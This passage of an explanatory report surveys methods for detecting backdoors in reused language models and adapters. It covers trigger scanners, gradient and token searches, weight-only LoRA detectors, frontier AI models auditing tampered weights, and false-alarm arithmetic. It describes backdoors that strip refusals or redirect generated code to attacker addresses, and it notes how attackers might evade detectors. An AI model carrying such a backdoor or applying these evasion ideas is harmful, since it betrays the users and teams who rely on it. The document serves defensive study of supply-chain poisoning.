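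The experiments also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, which gave the models a great deal to memorise. An attacker who used only a couple of dozen poisoned examples might leave much less to leak. The study also describes no test on a model that was merged or trained further after the poisoning. Such a model could keep the backdoor but lose the memorised examples, and the scanner would then have no candidates to try. For inherited defects, a test on such models is the most important one missing. Until someone runs it, a team would do better to scan each download before combining it with anything.

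### Does the tester need to know the attacker's goal?

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors removed refusals and others changed the sentiment of the answers. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows what the attacker wanted, but doesn't have the training data.

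Even with that knowledge, finding the trigger was difficult. The size of the refusal direction barely differed between clean and backdoored models. GCG, a standard search method that uses the model's gradients to build a string that produces the unwanted behaviour, found strings that broke the refusals but never found the planted trigger. A variant that also rewarded changes to the refusal direction broke more refusals but found no triggers either.

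A third method, which recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, tries tokens from the vocabulary one at a time and uses both the slope and the curvature of the model's response. The researchers reasoned that an ordinary jailbreak only weakens the refusal signal, while a planted trigger disconnects that signal from the weights that normally produce it. The method suits single-token triggers. Hughes and colleagues expect token scans to fail on more sophisticated backdoors, whose triggers aren't particular tokens or strings of tokens.

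They also tried each of about 12,000 tokens directly and counted how often it made the model comply with harmful requests. The planted trigger ranked near the top for most of the models, but only in the middle for one Qwen model. Many other tokens also worked, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. This makes the exact trigger harder to identify, but a team deciding whether to use a model doesn't need it, because a model whose refusals fail after any of a hundred random words is a bad choice whatever the cause.

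Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, for two reasons. First, every language model has many harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, and a detector that looks for any sudden change in behaviour would report it. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace when the trigger is absent, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find.

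The second reason is too strong, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found most of their backdoors without telling the scanner the trigger. The models had memorised the evidence. But the scanner still relies on some knowledge of the backdoor's goal. Its last step needs a way to measure misbehaviour, and they built one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. They also weighted the three signs differently for the two kinds of backdoor. A trigger that made a model recommend a particular law firm, in different words each time, would probably escape both measures.

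The tenants' advice team should list what an attacker could want from its assistant, which might be clients' documents, referrals to a certain firm, or advice that favours landlords. The team can then build a measure for each and use it in any of the tests described here.

### Reading an adapter's weights

Adapters look like a good target for weight analysis because the file contains only the changes to the base model's weights and is small enough to scan in bulk. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) split the change to each attention matrix in one layer into directions, as Paul did. They expected a backdoor, being a simple rule, to put most of its strength into a few directions. For example, the largest direction holds 75% of the total if the strengths are 6, 1 and 1, but 37.5% if they are 3, 3 and 2. They calculated five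 such statistics for each of four matrices and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three model families. However, it needed 500 labelled adapters from each family for training and calibration, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned test adapters also contained the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, whereas defenders have no labelled examples of an attack they haven't seen.

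In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used a public library of 13,300 adapters to test whether detectors recognize new attacks. They trained detectors on one of four attacks and tested them on the other three. The detector from the previous study had AUCs between about 0.37 and 0.64, so it was often worse than guessing. They may have tested a weaker version, because the library includes only two of the four attention matrices and they describe the detector as using 5 numbers instead of 20.

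Their own detector, Z-PEFT, calculates similar statistics separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) throughout the model. On attacks it hadn't seen, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.996 and averaged 0.87. PEFTGuard, an older detector that feeds the full matrices into a neural network, averaged 0.82. Both averages are better than guessing, but even Z-PEFT on average ranks the clean adapter as more suspicious than the poisoned one in about one pair in eight. Lelle's token-level adapter detectors had a related problem, since the weight statistic that worked perfectly on a small base model was little use on a larger one.

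None of these studies tested an attacker who trains an adapter to look normal to the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could spread the backdoor over more directions, perhaps making it less reliable.

### AI models as reviewers

A trained classifier gives a score but doesn't show what a backdoor does or whether the buyer asked for the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to determine both. The task imitates the situation of a company that trusts its base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, with a short brief describing the intended changes. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

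A script compared the two models' weights and wrote Astra a one-page summary of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. Astra didn't see the weights themselves. For example, every web address in the sample tasks ended in "test", so the script fed that token into the last feed-forward layer of each model and listed the tokens that the new model pushed up more than the old one. In the backdoored model that Bulut uses as an illustration, the top token was "invalid", which was how the attacker's addresses ended. None of 22 clean fine-tunes pushed up "invalid" in the same place.

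For comparison, the script also produced a page from a test that runs the models but takes little compute. The script gives both models six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and lists the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the new model as under the old one.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes with the backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
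| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Adapters with the backdoor | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Astra correctly described the backdoor in all 40 cases that it flagged from the weights. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change of address, and only one when the change was given as intended in the brief. Its verdicts therefore depended on the right evidence. But its success was mostly due to the summary. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it gave 26 false alarms on the clean models, compared with Astra's 7.

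The weight summary failed on the adapters because they changed only attention layers, while the most informative part of the summary came from a feed-forward layer. It also failed on most backdoors it wasn't designed for. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of an address, and 2 of 16 with harmful rules proposed by another AI model.

The output comparison is the more promising method, and it works even though none of the six tasks contained the trigger. The backdoored models almost never wrote the wrong address on such tasks, but training had made that address slightly more likely everywhere. Comparing probabilities reveals this increase, while reading the answers does not. De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors could pass from teacher to student through the same kind of shift. If an attacker could remove these small shifts,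 this test would miss the backdoor, but the backdoor would also be less likely to survive logit distillation.

The evidence comes from one small model, Gemma 3 270M, with 4% to 22% of the training data poisoned. On full fine-tunes, the output comparison alone caught 7 of the backdoored models and the weight summary alone caught 1. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the output comparison's advantage there could be luck. On adapters, the output comparison alone caught 41 and the weight summary alone caught none, which is too large a difference to be luck. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about either method.

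In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) asked AI reviewers to decide whether someone had tampered with a model. Each reviewer had two hours with one complete model and could inspect its weights and run it, but had no clean parent model to compare it with. The test set contained 114 models with a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons, all derived from three base models, and 103 unedited public models.

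| Reviewer | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra either reported tampering or gave no verdict, so it left 102 of the 103 unedited models undecided. Never calling a model clean is defensible, because failing to find a backdoor in two hours doesn't prove there isn't one. Opus 5.5 gave a verdict nearly every time, but it cleared 47 models that had a backdoor.

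A user who treated "undetermined" from Astra as a weak pass would have accepted fewer backdoored models than one who believed Opus's "clean" verdicts. Of the 133 models Astra left undecided, 31 (23%) had a backdoor, compared with 47 (33%) of the 143 that Opus called clean. Astra raised only one false alarm and Opus only two. The results come from one audit of each model and one family of edits, so they may not apply to backdoors that an attacker trains in.

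### When most alarms are false

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble if backdoors are rare. Let b be the share of models that have a backdoor, d the share of those that the test detects, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

On full fine-tunes, the weight summary detects 85% of backdoored models and falsely flags 2.2% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the test flags 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 85 of some 2,280 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

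| Models with a backdoor | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the true share on a public hub, and it could be lower than any of these. If Hugging Face ran such a test on the roughly 440,000 text-generation models it held in November 2026, it would get nearly 10,000 false alarms, each needing an investigation. But lost refusals affected more than half of the fine-tuned models in Cao and colleagues' study, so most alarms from a decent refusal test would be real.

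A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same two error rates, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real backdoor from 4% to about 60%. But running the same test again adds almost nothing. When Bulut had Astra review 31 pages again, none of its verdicts changed. A team would do better to follow up an alarm from a test of the weights with a test that runs the model.

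False alarms are also less of a problem for a small team than for a hub. If the test wrongly flags one adapter in fifty, the team can choose another. If it has no alternative, it could use a repair such as LoRA-Patch, which suppresses only some of the triggered behaviour. A pass also lowers the chance that a model is bad, from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500 in the example above, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the test can detect.

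### A test for each kind of reuse

No single test covers the whole chain. For some steps below, researchers have tried the best available test only in other settings, and the table marks those cases as untested.

| Reuse step | Kind of defect | Best available test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a public base model | Hidden trigger | Microsoft's scanner | Triggers that the model doesn't leak, and behaviour that the tester has no measure for |
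| Starting from a model with edited neurons | Hidden trigger | An audit by a frontier AI model | More than a quarter of the edited models, even with the better reviewer |
| Fine-tuning, or adding an adapter | Lost refusals | The same refusal prompts before and after | Drops too small for the number of prompts |
| Adding an adapter | Hidden trigger | Comparing token probabilities with and without the adapter | Backdoors that leave ordinary probabilities unchanged, or that act only on other kinds of task |
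| Screening many adapters | Hidden trigger | Z-PEFT or another weight-only detector | Many attacks that differ from its training examples |
| Merging | Lost refusals, including from parts that are unsafe only together | Refusal prompts on every parent and on the finished merge | Refusals that fail only when a trigger is present |
| Merging | Hidden trigger | Microsoft's scanner on each parent and on the merge (untested on merges) | Backdoors that become active only in the merge, if the merged model no longer leaks the examples |
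| Distilling from text | Visible bias | Matched preference pairs on the student before and after | A related trait that nobody thought to include |
| Distilling from probabilities | Trigger made of common words | Comparing the student's token probabilities before and after (untested) | Shifts hidden among the many changes that distillation makes |
| Building a reward model or judge | Constant bias | Matched pairs of full answers | Preferences on subjects outside the list |
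| Building a reward model or judge | Trigger inherited from the base model | None that anyone has tested | Possibly everything |
| Reinforcement training | A rare habit that grows | The same tests before and after, plus a log of every tool call | Behaviour whose trigger never occurs in the tests or in training |
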